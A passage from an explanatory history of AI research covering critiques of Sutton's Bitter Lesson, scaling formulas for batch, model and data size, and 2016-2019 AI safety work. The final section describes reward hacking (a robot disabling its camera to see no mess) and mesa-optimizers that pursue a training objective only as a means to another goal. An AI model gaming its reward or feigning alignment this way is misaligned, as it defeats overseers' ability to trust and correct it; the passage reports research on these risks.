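The result is weaker evidence against Whiteson's position. Researchers also designed the transformer, and cutting an image into patches is itself an assumption about images. Their design replaced a specific assumption with more general ones. Sutton now says something similar. He told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns how specific the built-in knowledge should be.

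Brooks also objected that most machine learning problems required a person to design a network specifically for them. This has become much less true. The transformer took ingenuity to design, but developers now use it for text, images and many other kinds of data.

Brooks's objection about datasets has held up better. He described a vision system for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognize red in almost any light. The network could not do this, and Brooks doubted that "measly tens of millions" of images would teach it to. He argued that if developers instead assembled a huge labelled dataset, they would be putting the knowledge in through the labels.

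Facebook's hashtag study had already avoided much of the deliberate work Brooks had in mind, but its networks were still easy to fool. The hashtags also came from people, though they hadn't written them to teach a machine. People also wrote the web pages that language models learn from, and critics later raised Brooks's objection about those pages too.

### Cost, energy and the end of Moore's law

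Brooks thought a fair comparison should count the total cost of a method. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and he did not consider this sustainable. Moore's law was slowing, and he reported that some computer architects put the doubling time for a single chip at 20 years instead of one. Faster machines also used more power. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

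These points cast more doubt on Sutton's explanation than on his conclusion. Sutton called the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for his lesson. But the growth in training compute that OpenAI had measured came mainly from developers buying and using more chips, and little of it came from Moore's law. Spending has kept rising, so Brooks was wrong about how soon high costs would stop progress, though he was right that university departments would be unable to afford the largest experiments. Because spending cannot grow indefinitely, a claim about the very long run still depends on cheaper computation.

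Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who described himself as a "non-expert outsider", guessed that computation per dollar might improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He pointed to specialized chips and stacking circuits in three dimensions. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. His guess is surprisingly optimistic, since he also expected Moore's law to keep slowing.

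On energy, a reader of Brooks's post pointed out that people need about 10,000 hours to master a skill, whereas a network might train for a few days. A 20-watt brain uses 200 kilowatt-hours in 10,000 hours, as much as a 2,500-watt computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks replied that the 10,000 hours are for becoming an expert, and that children learn in seconds many concepts that a network needs millions of examples to learn.

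People still learn language from far less data than language models do. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that a person needs about 10,000 times less data than a small model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and that model is still weaker than GPT-4 in most respects.

Sutton has since adopted a target close to Brooks's comparison. Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, hopes to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology. Sutton argues that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version today would be enough. His calculation relies on the rate of progress that Brooks disputed.

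### Scarce data and exact laws

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought Sutton had neglected data. Clark (2019) quotes him in *Import AI 143* as saying that the most fundamental lesson of machine learning is the trade-off between bias and variance. A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so when it has few examples, its answers depend heavily on which ones it was trained on, a problem called variance. A model with strong built-in assumptions is steadier, but it has a lasting error, called bias, if those assumptions are wrong. Welling concluded that people should supply knowledge where data are scarce and can leave it out where data are plentiful.

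Welling's example was the self-driving car. Dangerous situations are rare, so a car cannot simply collect thousands of examples of each, and a faster computer does not provide them. He suggested building in some physics and using models that generate additional examples.

In 2026, Sonya Huang, a host of Sequoia's podcast, told Sutton and Javed that many new self-driving companies trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads. Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and corrected it whenever it proved unrealistic. If Huang's description is right, Welling's approach works, because a simulator contains a lot of human knowledge about roads and physics. The drawback, as Javed's reply suggests, is that each new task needs its own team of experts. He and Sutton want the system to learn its own simulator from experience. Welling also thought that general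 intelligence would require learning with a model of the world, so he disagrees with them mainly about whether people or the system should build that model.

The clearest evidence against Sutton's advice comes from science. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist whom Nielsen quotes, said that ordinary deep learning was nearly hopeless for some problems in lattice field theory, which describes subatomic particles using a grid of points. They became tractable when researchers built in the relevant symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves the physics the same, as when rotating a molecule does not change its energy. A network without this symmetry built in has to learn it from examples of the molecule in many orientations. NequIP, a 2022 network that predicts the forces between atoms, has rotational symmetry built in, and its developers reported that it beat existing models with up to 1,000 times less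 training data.

Sutton had listed symmetries among the things developers should not build in. To reconcile the evidence, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to express mathematically.

Irreducible error helps to explain why. A rule about how people pronounce a word is only roughly true, so a program that must obey it will keep making some mistakes however much data it gets, and a more flexible program can eventually make fewer. The rotational symmetry of a molecule is exact, so building it in reduces the data needed without adding irreducible error. Convolution may lie between these cases, because objects can appear anywhere in a photograph but the sky is usually at the top.

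Researchers still have to decide whether exact knowledge is worth their time. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure*, an article about the role of mathematics in machine learning, concedes that over the past decade carefully designed, mathematically principled networks brought only marginal improvements, while scaling up produced remarkable new abilities. Welling still defended such designs in TWIML AI's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), arguing that ideas from physics could inspire networks that go beyond the current approach to scaling.

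### The choice of cases

Sutton chose his four cases after search or learning had already won in all of them, so they cannot show how often such methods fail. Nielsen offered some opposing examples. Programmers write operating systems and pocket calculators using explicit rules, and human understanding has improved our ability to factor large numbers far more than Moore's law has. Nielsen answered the possible objection that these are not AI problems by saying that it defines AI as whatever is difficult for rule-based methods, which guarantees Sutton's conclusion. AI systems now write a great deal of software, but that software still consists of explicit rules.

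Even Sutton's first example, chess, is less clear than he made it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One feature applied when a pawn on the same file as a rook might open the file by capturing an enemy pawn, and it gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an open file. Deep Blue's developers considered this feature critically important in the second game of the match.

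AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, later mastered chess with no such features, starting only from the rules. The history of chess therefore supports Sutton's argument when viewed over 20 years, but not as of 1997. Nielsen guessed, without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He was very likely right, because the fastest supercomputer of that year performed about a trillion operations a second, and at that speed AlphaGo Zero's training would have taken some 5,000 years.

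*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) presents Stockfish, the top chess program, as a case that doesn't fit Sutton's argument. Stockfish's developers had added a neural network for judging positions but kept their hand-written rules, expecting the two to work better together. After a few years they deleted the rules, which made up a quarter of the program's code and by then helped only slightly. The deletion closely follows the pattern Sutton described, but Stockfish still uses many hand-designed methods to decide which moves are worth examining.

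Nielsen's most important objection was to the word "ultimately". Sutton gave no date, so a researcher cannot tell whether general methods should win in 5 years or in 100. A 2022 DeepMind paper had the same problem. According to the Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson*, it restated the lesson as a tendency for general models to overtake specialized ones "eventually". Whenever a knowledge-based method is ahead, a defender of the thesis can answer that not enough time has passed.

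The thesis also risks being true by definition. If "general methods" means methods that keep improving with more computation, they will win as computation keeps growing. But Sutton also claims that such methods exist for most of the problems AI researchers care about, and that built-in knowledge usually gets in their way. He proposed no test of this, but researchers could choose a task, decide in advance what counts as built-in knowledge, and compare a general method with a knowledge-based one over, say, a thousandfold range of compute. If the knowledge-based method kept its lead throughout, that would count against the thesis. If the gap closed at a steady rate, researchers could estimate when the general method would overtake it.

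Wikipedia's article also cites a study that supports Sutton's thesis, based on 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The sample is larger than Sutton's four anecdotes, but it comes from computer vision, one of the fields he had already chosen as examples.

In *The Better Lesson?*, published in 2026, Bastian Rieck doubts that anyone can use the lesson to choose between new ideas. Yann LeCun described convolutional networks in 1989, but they did not decisively beat other vision systems until 2012. A reviewer in the 1980s could have extrapolated Moore's law but not foreseen that graphics processors would be ideal for training neural networks. Rieck argues that LeCun's design would have looked unscalable by the standards many reviewers now apply.

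In *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), Katherine Bailey questioned what the victories had shown. Researchers chose chess because they assumed a machine would need something like human intelligence to play it well. Deep Blue won without it, so it achieved the measurable target but not the goal behind it. Bailey thought any target precise enough to measure could probably be reached without intelligence. Her argument doesn't contradict Sutton's history, and it matters less in speech recognition, where people just want the words transcribed. Chollet made a related argument later in 2019, when he distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills.

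Bailey also describes *A Meta Lesson*, a reply in which Andy Kitchen argued that building systems that learn better ways of learning would take both human ingenuity and massive computation. Sutton had recommended "meta-methods" himself, and his plans for Oak Lab are close to Kitchen's position. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate learning rate for each parameter, which requires people to invent the method and computers to run it at scale.

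### Sutton and his critics on language models

Many developers took *The Bitter Lesson* as a justification for building larger language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton this in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, but Sutton was not sure that these models were an example of his lesson. They use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expected the supply of text to run out and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Language models would then be another case of built-in knowledge that helps at first and later holds back progress.

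Patel replied that people who work on language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience. They want to start from a pretrained model because it already gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. As evidence, he cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, but he thought this was a special case because the rules of mathematics are known in advance, whereas an agent in the physical world has to find out what its actions will do.

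Sutton argued that starting from human knowledge had in practice "always turned out to be bad", because researchers become locked into it, though he had no objection to it in principle. His best example is Go, where AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger than DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which had learned partly from them.

Go is an unusually favourable case for Sutton's argument, because a program can easily play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask argues that learning everything from scratch would mean repeating much of what evolution and human culture have already done, which would take an enormous amount of computation. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel compares pretraining to fossil fuels, which were limited but a necessary step towards something better. He accepts that language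 models learn inefficiently and stop learning once in use, but sees imitation and reinforcement learning as a continuum. A less sympathetic response, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, calls Sutton's account of language models "deeply confused", in particular his claim that they have no goals.

So far, Patel's approach has worked better. The leading systems of late 2026 are pretrained on human text and then trained with reinforcement learning, and no system that learned only from its own experience has matched their range. Sutton could answer that the limits of human data will matter later, but this has the same weakness as the word "ultimately" in his essay, since neither gives a date.

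In the 2026 podcast, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said they showed how far a method could go by scaling with computation, but he expected them also to show how dependence on human knowledge eventually holds a system back. Huang asked whether synthetic data (training examples generated by a program) would remove this limit. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good.

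Sutton partly acknowledges that mathematics is an exception. With a proof checker, a model can generate attempts and learn from the correct ones without an expert to judge them. This may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, agrees with Sutton that language models depend on human knowledge but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, she argues that scaling increased this dependence. Developers stopped writing rules about language, but they now need vastly more text and often select it to improve scores on particular tests. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples now replace each rule.

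Rogers thinks the analogy with games was misleading from the start, because a program can generate unlimited games but people have to write texts. She sees no way to do without human contributors when a system must model human knowledge itself. She therefore wants developers to trace which contributions improve a model and reward the people who made them, whereas Sutton wants systems that no longer need those contributions.

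When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI systems could do research, Sutton said it was an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

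## Formulas for batch size, model size and data size, December 2018 to January 2020

From late 2018, researchers began to work out how many examples to use per update, how to enlarge a network, and how model size and data together determine the error. Sutton's essay contained no formula, and Baidu's curves related error only to the amount of data.

### The gradient noise scale

To train faster on more chips, developers usually give each chip part of the batch and average the results. This works only while a larger batch still improves each update. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a way to predict the batch size at which this benefit runs out.

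For each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every example gives a somewhat different gradient, and averaging over B examples divides the variance by B. With a small batch the average is mostly noise, so doubling the batch is nearly as good as making two separate updates. With a very large batch the average is already almost exact, and doubling it wastes computation. The turning point is near the gradient noise scale:

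noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Here G is the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples, and |G|² is the sum of its squared components. The numerator, tr(Σ), is the variance of the gradient between single examples, added up over all parameters. If this variance is 1,000 times |G|², the noise scale is 1,000 examples, and in a batch of that size the remaining noise is as large as the gradient.

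This version assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is unrealistic but makes the noise scale easy to measure. The squared length of a gradient measured on a batch of size B is, on average, |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Each chip computes a gradient for its own share of the batch before the chips average them, so a developer can measure the squared length at two batch sizes with almost no extra work and solve the two resulting equations for |G|² and tr(Σ).

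The OpenAI researchers also derived a trade-off between S, the number of updates needed to reach a given performance, and E, the number of examples processed on the way:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the fewest updates training could take to reach a given level of performance, using very large batches. E_min is the fewest examples it could take, using very small batches. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and training at that size takes 2S_min updates and 2E_min examples.

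"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" measured an average critical batch size of about 15,000 images for ImageNet. Suppose the minimum number of updates is 10,000 and each chip can handle 150 images at a time. The minimum number of images processed is then 15,000 × 10,000, or 150 million.

| Chips | Images per update | Updates | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 110,000 | 165 million |
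| 100 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 300 million |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 11,000 | 1,650 million |

Ignoring communication between chips, going from 10 chips to 100 makes training 5.5 times as fast and takes 1.8 times the arithmetic. Going from 100 chips to 1,000 makes it only 1.8 times as fast and takes 5.5 times the arithmetic.

McCandlish and colleagues compared the predicted and measured limits on tasks ranging from tiny images to Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The table gives averages over a training run.

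| Task | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing pictures of house numbers | 2 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 900 | 200 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,000 | 900 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text, in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Atari games, in frames | 1,000 to 20,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one, in frames | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Dota 2, five against five, in frames | 24 million | Over 8 million |

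The last critical batch size is only a lower bound, because measuring it would have taken too much compute. The predictions are rough, and the first is off by a factor of 20. But the critical batch sizes span a factor of at least 200,000, so even a rough prediction can save a lot of trial and error.

The noise scale grew during training, because the gradient shrinks as a model improves. Language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale when their losses were equal. Larger models could eventually use larger batches, but only because they reached a lower loss.

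These results were relevant to how long the growth in training compute could continue. The noise scale for Dota 2 was roughly a thousand times that for Atari, but learning Dota 2 took far fewer than a thousand times as many updates. The researchers suggested that developers might be able to spread much of the extra compute needed for more powerful models over more chips, instead of waiting longer for each run.

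They also cited Baidu's 2017 study as earlier work on how learning scales and thanked two of its authors, Joel Hestness and Heewoo Jun, for comments on a draft. Amodei and Kaplan therefore knew of Baidu's power laws more than a year before OpenAI published its own.

### Google's independent measurements

A month earlier, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google had released a much larger set of measurements in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of dataset, network and training algorithm. They searched for the best learning rate separately at each batch size, because a rate chosen for small batches puts large ones at a disadvantage.

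In every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed, then helped less, and eventually did not help at all. OpenAI's trade-off formula gives a curve like this, so two groups using different methods agreed on the shape.

They agreed less on what sets the limit. The OpenAI researchers expected it to depend mainly on the difficulty of the task and the loss reached. Shallue and colleagues found that the dataset usually mattered less than the network and the training algorithm. Transformers could use larger batches than LSTMs on the same text, and narrow transformers could use larger batches than wide ones. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, also raised the limit considerably. The simplified noise scale has no term for the training algorithm, which may be one reason its predictions were often several times too high or too low.

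The Google team found no evidence that large batches make the final network worse. They attributed much of the earlier disagreement to differences in tuning and compute budgets.

### EfficientNet's rule for enlarging a network

There are several ways to spend extra compute on a larger image network. A developer can add layers (depth), add filters to each layer (width) or feed in more detailed pictures (resolution). Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, found that increasing just one of these soon brought little benefit, with ImageNet accuracy levelling off at around 80%. They increased all three together, multiplying

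depth by 1.2^φ, width by 1.1^φ and resolution by 1.15^φ,

where the developer chooses φ according to the compute available. Doubling the depth doubles the arithmetic, but doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it. The factors therefore had to satisfy 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 2, so that raising φ by one roughly doubles the arithmetic per image. With φ = 4, the network has 2.1 times as many layers, each 1.5 times as wide, and takes pictures 1.7 times as large in each direction.

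Tan and Le found the three factors with a small search on their smallest network and reused them for all the larger ones. The largest reached 84.3% accuracy, matching a network with 8.4 times as many parameters. Part of this efficiency came from the smallest network itself, which an automated search had designed. It scored 77.1% with 5.3 million parameters, against 76.0% for ResNet-50, a standard network with 26 million.

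The rule specifies how to build a larger network but does not predict its error. In the published results, error falls with the number of parameters at a slope of about −0.25 among the smallest networks and −0.12 between the third-smallest and the largest. All the networks were trained on the same standard ImageNet images, so a shortage of data could explain the flattening. Checking this requires a formula that includes both data size and model size.

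### A joint formula for data and model size

In September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, published a formula for predicting error from model and dataset size in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They trained networks on a grid of model and dataset sizes. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 in all 49 combinations of seven widths and seven amounts of data. The narrowest network had 1/4,096 of the usual parameters, and the smallest dataset was 1/64 of the full set.

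Rosenfeld and colleagues changed only the network's width, whereas Baidu's researchers had searched for the best network at each dataset size. A developer could then know in advance which large network a prediction referred to, without another search.

They repeated the experiment on five smaller image datasets: two of everyday photographs, one of textures, one of aircraft and one of frames from videos of human actions. They also used three text datasets, with 0.9 million, 2 million and 100 million words, training LSTMs on the smaller two and a transformer on the largest.

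With the data held fixed, error fell roughly as a power of model size and then levelled off, at a height that depended on the amount of data. The same happened with the roles reversed. The simplest formula with both properties has one power-law term for data (n), one for model size (m) and a constant:

x = n^−α + b × m^−β + c.

A larger model barely helps when data is scarce, because the first term dominates, and more data barely helps when the model is small, because the second term dominates.

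As n or m approaches zero, x grows without limit, but a classifier should not do much worse than guessing. The group therefore added a correction. They wrote it with complex numbers, but it is equivalent to

error = ε₀ × x / √(x² + η²),

where ε₀ is the error from random guessing, 99.9% on ImageNet. When x is much larger than η, the error is close to ε₀. When x is much smaller, the error is almost proportional to x. The formula thus reproduces all three regions of Baidu's learning curve. The researchers chose this correction for convenience and had no theory behind it.

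For ImageNet, the fitted values were α = 0.75, β = 0.61, b = 0.76, c = 3.63 and η = 18.5. The group did not specify units, but the values give sensible errors if n and m are fractions of the full dataset and the full network. With an eighth of the images and a sixteenth of the parameters:

x = 8^0.75 + 0.76 × 16^0.61 + 3.63 = 4.76 + 4.12 + 3.63 = 12.51

error = 0.999 × 12.51 / √(12.51² + 18.5²) ≈ 56%.

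For the full network and dataset, x = 1 + 0.76 + 3.63 = 5.39, and the predicted error is 28%. The same calculation gives a predicted error for any other combination of network and dataset size.

| Images | Parameters | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/16 | 56% |
| 1/8 | All | 44% |
| All | 1/16 | 43% |
| All | All | 28% |
| All | 10 times | 25% |
| 10 times | All | 24% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 21% |
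| Unlimited | Unlimited | 19% |

A well-tuned ResNet-50 has an error of 24% on the full dataset, so the fixed training settings probably cost some accuracy.

### How well the joint formula predicted

The researchers first tested the formula on combinations they had left out of the fit. On ImageNet and the largest text dataset, the mean and standard deviation of the relative errors were both under 2%. Across all nine datasets, the mean was below 1% and the standard deviation was below 5%. The standard deviation is more informative because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the mean.

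In a harder test, they fitted the formula only to networks with at most 1/16 of the parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the data, and extrapolated to larger runs. On ImageNet the predictions were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. At an error rate of 28%, a 4.5% difference is about 1.3 percentage points. On the largest text dataset the predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

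Extrapolation worked poorly on the texture, aircraft and video-frame datasets when the small networks still did little better than guessing. Baidu's researchers had run into the same problem.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' ImageNet fit puts the constant c, the irreducible error, at about 19%. This was a limit for one design with one set of training settings. They described it as a property of the dataset, but the largest EfficientNet had already achieved 15.7% error without additional photographs.

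The group also derived a rule for saving compute. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, training compute is proportional to m × n. The cheapest way to reach a given error then satisfies

b × β × n^α = α × m^β.

The exponents for the largest text dataset, 0.74 for data and 0.56 for model size, imply that a developer with ten times the compute should use a model 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as much text. The researchers did not test this rule.

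### Double descent

The joint formula assumes that error never rises as data or model size grows. But on the video frames, error rose slightly for the largest networks, which the group confirmed was overfitting. Research published around the same time showed that such a rise can be large and that error can then fall again.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes a pattern in which test error first falls as a network gets more parameters, then rises as the network becomes able to fit the training examples too closely. Test error can fall again beyond the interpolation threshold, where the network fits every training example perfectly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2018 and named it double descent.

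Fitting a curve to 20 noisy points shows why. Exactly one polynomial with 20 coefficients passes through all the points, and it may swing wildly between them. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many polynomials fit, and training can find a much smoother one. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a polynomial of degree 1,000 fits every point and still stays close to the true curve.

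Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed double descent in modern deep networks that December. They found that error could also fall, rise and fall again during training, as the same network made more passes through its data. They proposed that error peaks when the largest number of examples the training procedure can fit is about equal to the size of the dataset.

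This explains why more data can make a network worse. A network that easily fits 10,000 examples may only just fit 40,000, which puts it in the range where error peaks. In some experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, even quadrupling the data increased the error.

Double descent therefore makes it harder to extrapolate from small experiments. A researcher who stopped enlarging a network when its error first rose would miss the second fall, and one who measured the slope near the threshold could get the wrong sign. Double descent also helps reconcile the older theory, in which extra parameters raised the error, with the success of very large networks.

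Double descent threatened scaling laws less than these results might suggest. Emam and colleagues note that the effect is strongest when some labels are wrong and weaker when developers stop training early. One of the best-known demonstrations, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces, used small photographs, 15% of them deliberately mislabeled. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, perhaps because of ordinary practices such as early stopping.

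Double descent is not unique to deep learning either. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a linear model and traces it back to about three decades before Belkin's work.

### What OpenAI added in January 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues combined a joint formula for data and model size with the critical batch size. They acknowledged that Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a similar formula. The table compares the two studies.

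| | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Image networks, LSTMs and one transformer | Mainly transformers |
| Largest model | About 45 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Range of model sizes | Up to 16,000-fold | 2 million-fold |
| Largest text dataset | 100 million words | 23 billion tokens |
| Range of data | Up to 64-fold | About 1,000-fold |
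| Irreducible error in the formula | Yes | No |
| Error as a function of compute | Not measured | Power law with exponent −0.050 |
| Use of ten times the compute | Model 3.7 times as large, 2.7 times the text (derived from one fit) | Model 5.4 times as large, 1.9 times the text |

The compute measurements covered eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's proportions hardly affected its performance if its total size stayed the same, so language models did not need a rule like EfficientNet's for balancing them. They saw no sign of double descent.

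The budget rule was practical because the critical batch size grew as the loss fell, so most of the additional text could go into larger batches. With ten times the compute, a developer with enough chips could therefore train a much larger model with only about 7% more updates.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers revised the rule and concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each would grow about 3.2-fold. This split is closer to the one implied by the 2019 text fit than to OpenAI's, but the agreement may be partly luck because the 2019 fit came from models of at most 41 million parameters.

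## What AI safety researchers studied and forecast from 2017 to 2019

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, or getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. The best-known research programmes of 2016 to 2019 dealt with agents that learn by trial and error, theories of reasoning, or advanced AI in general. Language models played a small part until late 2019, although some safety researchers were building them. Amodei, for example, co-wrote five of the period's main safety papers and also helped measure the growth in training compute and create GPT-2.

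### Agents that learn from rewards

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five problems that researchers could study with existing methods, whereas public discussion of AI accidents often concerned superintelligent machines. The paper illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
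| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a lost phone because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Penalizing every change to the office can backfire because it gives the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything too. Developers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do damage.

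Amodei's group expected these problems to grow as reinforcement learning improved, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as developers gave systems more autonomy. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". A model that only writes text would have seemed a low priority by that reasoning.

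Reward hacking is hard to avoid when nobody can write a formula for the desired behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people choose between examples instead. A person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

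P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have the same total predicted reward, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 50%, and if the first clip's total is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. People keep comparing new clips of the agent's behaviour while it learns to maximize the predicted reward, which makes it harder for the agent to exploit mistakes in the predictions. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

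### Supervising systems that know more than people

This method fails when people cannot tell which behaviour is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge. The paper came out in May, the same month OpenAI published its analysis of training compute.

If one agent states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and another disputes the answer, the first must give a count for each half of the range, and the second picks the half whose count it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half. After about 30 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A judge who could not have counted all the primes can therefore catch a false answer.

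The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said had to be tested case by case. In their small experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. They wanted agents to eventually debate in ordinary language, but wrote that unrestricted dialogue models "remain far from human performance".

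That October, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) suggested a different method, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, so its copies can help with harder questions in the next round. For example, to find where a card ends up after 64 identical shuffles, the person can ask where it is after 32, and then where another 32 would send it from there.

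On five tasks of this kind, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training with correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiment did not show whether people can split up real questions this way. The researchers used a transformer and noted that imitating a person on realistic tasks might require "a high-quality language model". Both proposals therefore gave safety researchers a reason to want better language models, but neither included a forecast of when such models would exist.

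### Idealized agents, services and learned goals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, worked on more abstract questions. Its agenda for machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016), covered eight areas and required that solutions still work for systems much more capable than existing ones. This ruled out methods that depended on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

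MIRI's best-known work of 2018 reexamined the theory of rational action. Traditional theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), based on essays from the previous year, surveyed the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it is trying to understand. Such an agent cannot hold a complete model of the world, because the model has to fit inside the agent. It must also reason about itself as a physical object whose parts can change or work against each other. Almost any agent would face these problems, whatever its design, so the survey did not depend on a forecast about neural networks.

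In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task, and doubted that it had to be a single agent. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop that January, he argued that research and development is itself a set of tasks, and that as AI automates more of them, it speeds up the creation of new services until the collection can do anything people can. General intelligence would then be the ability to develop new services, and agents would be one of many products.

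OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, but that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observed that a training program searches for parameters that score well, and that it might find a network that also searches, for example by comparing plans. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its goal could differ from the one its developers trained it for.

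Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The goals "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They used "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the network's goal to the training objective, and "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the training objective to what the developers want. They worried most about a network that had learned enough about the training objective to pursue it only as a means to a different goal.

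This argument extends beyond reinforcement learning, because any sufficiently flexible network might learn to search. But the paper's examples of learned search came from reinforcement learning, and Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise "very poorly understood". They had no data on whether larger networks were more likely to become mesa-optimizers.

### Christiano's case for planning around existing methods

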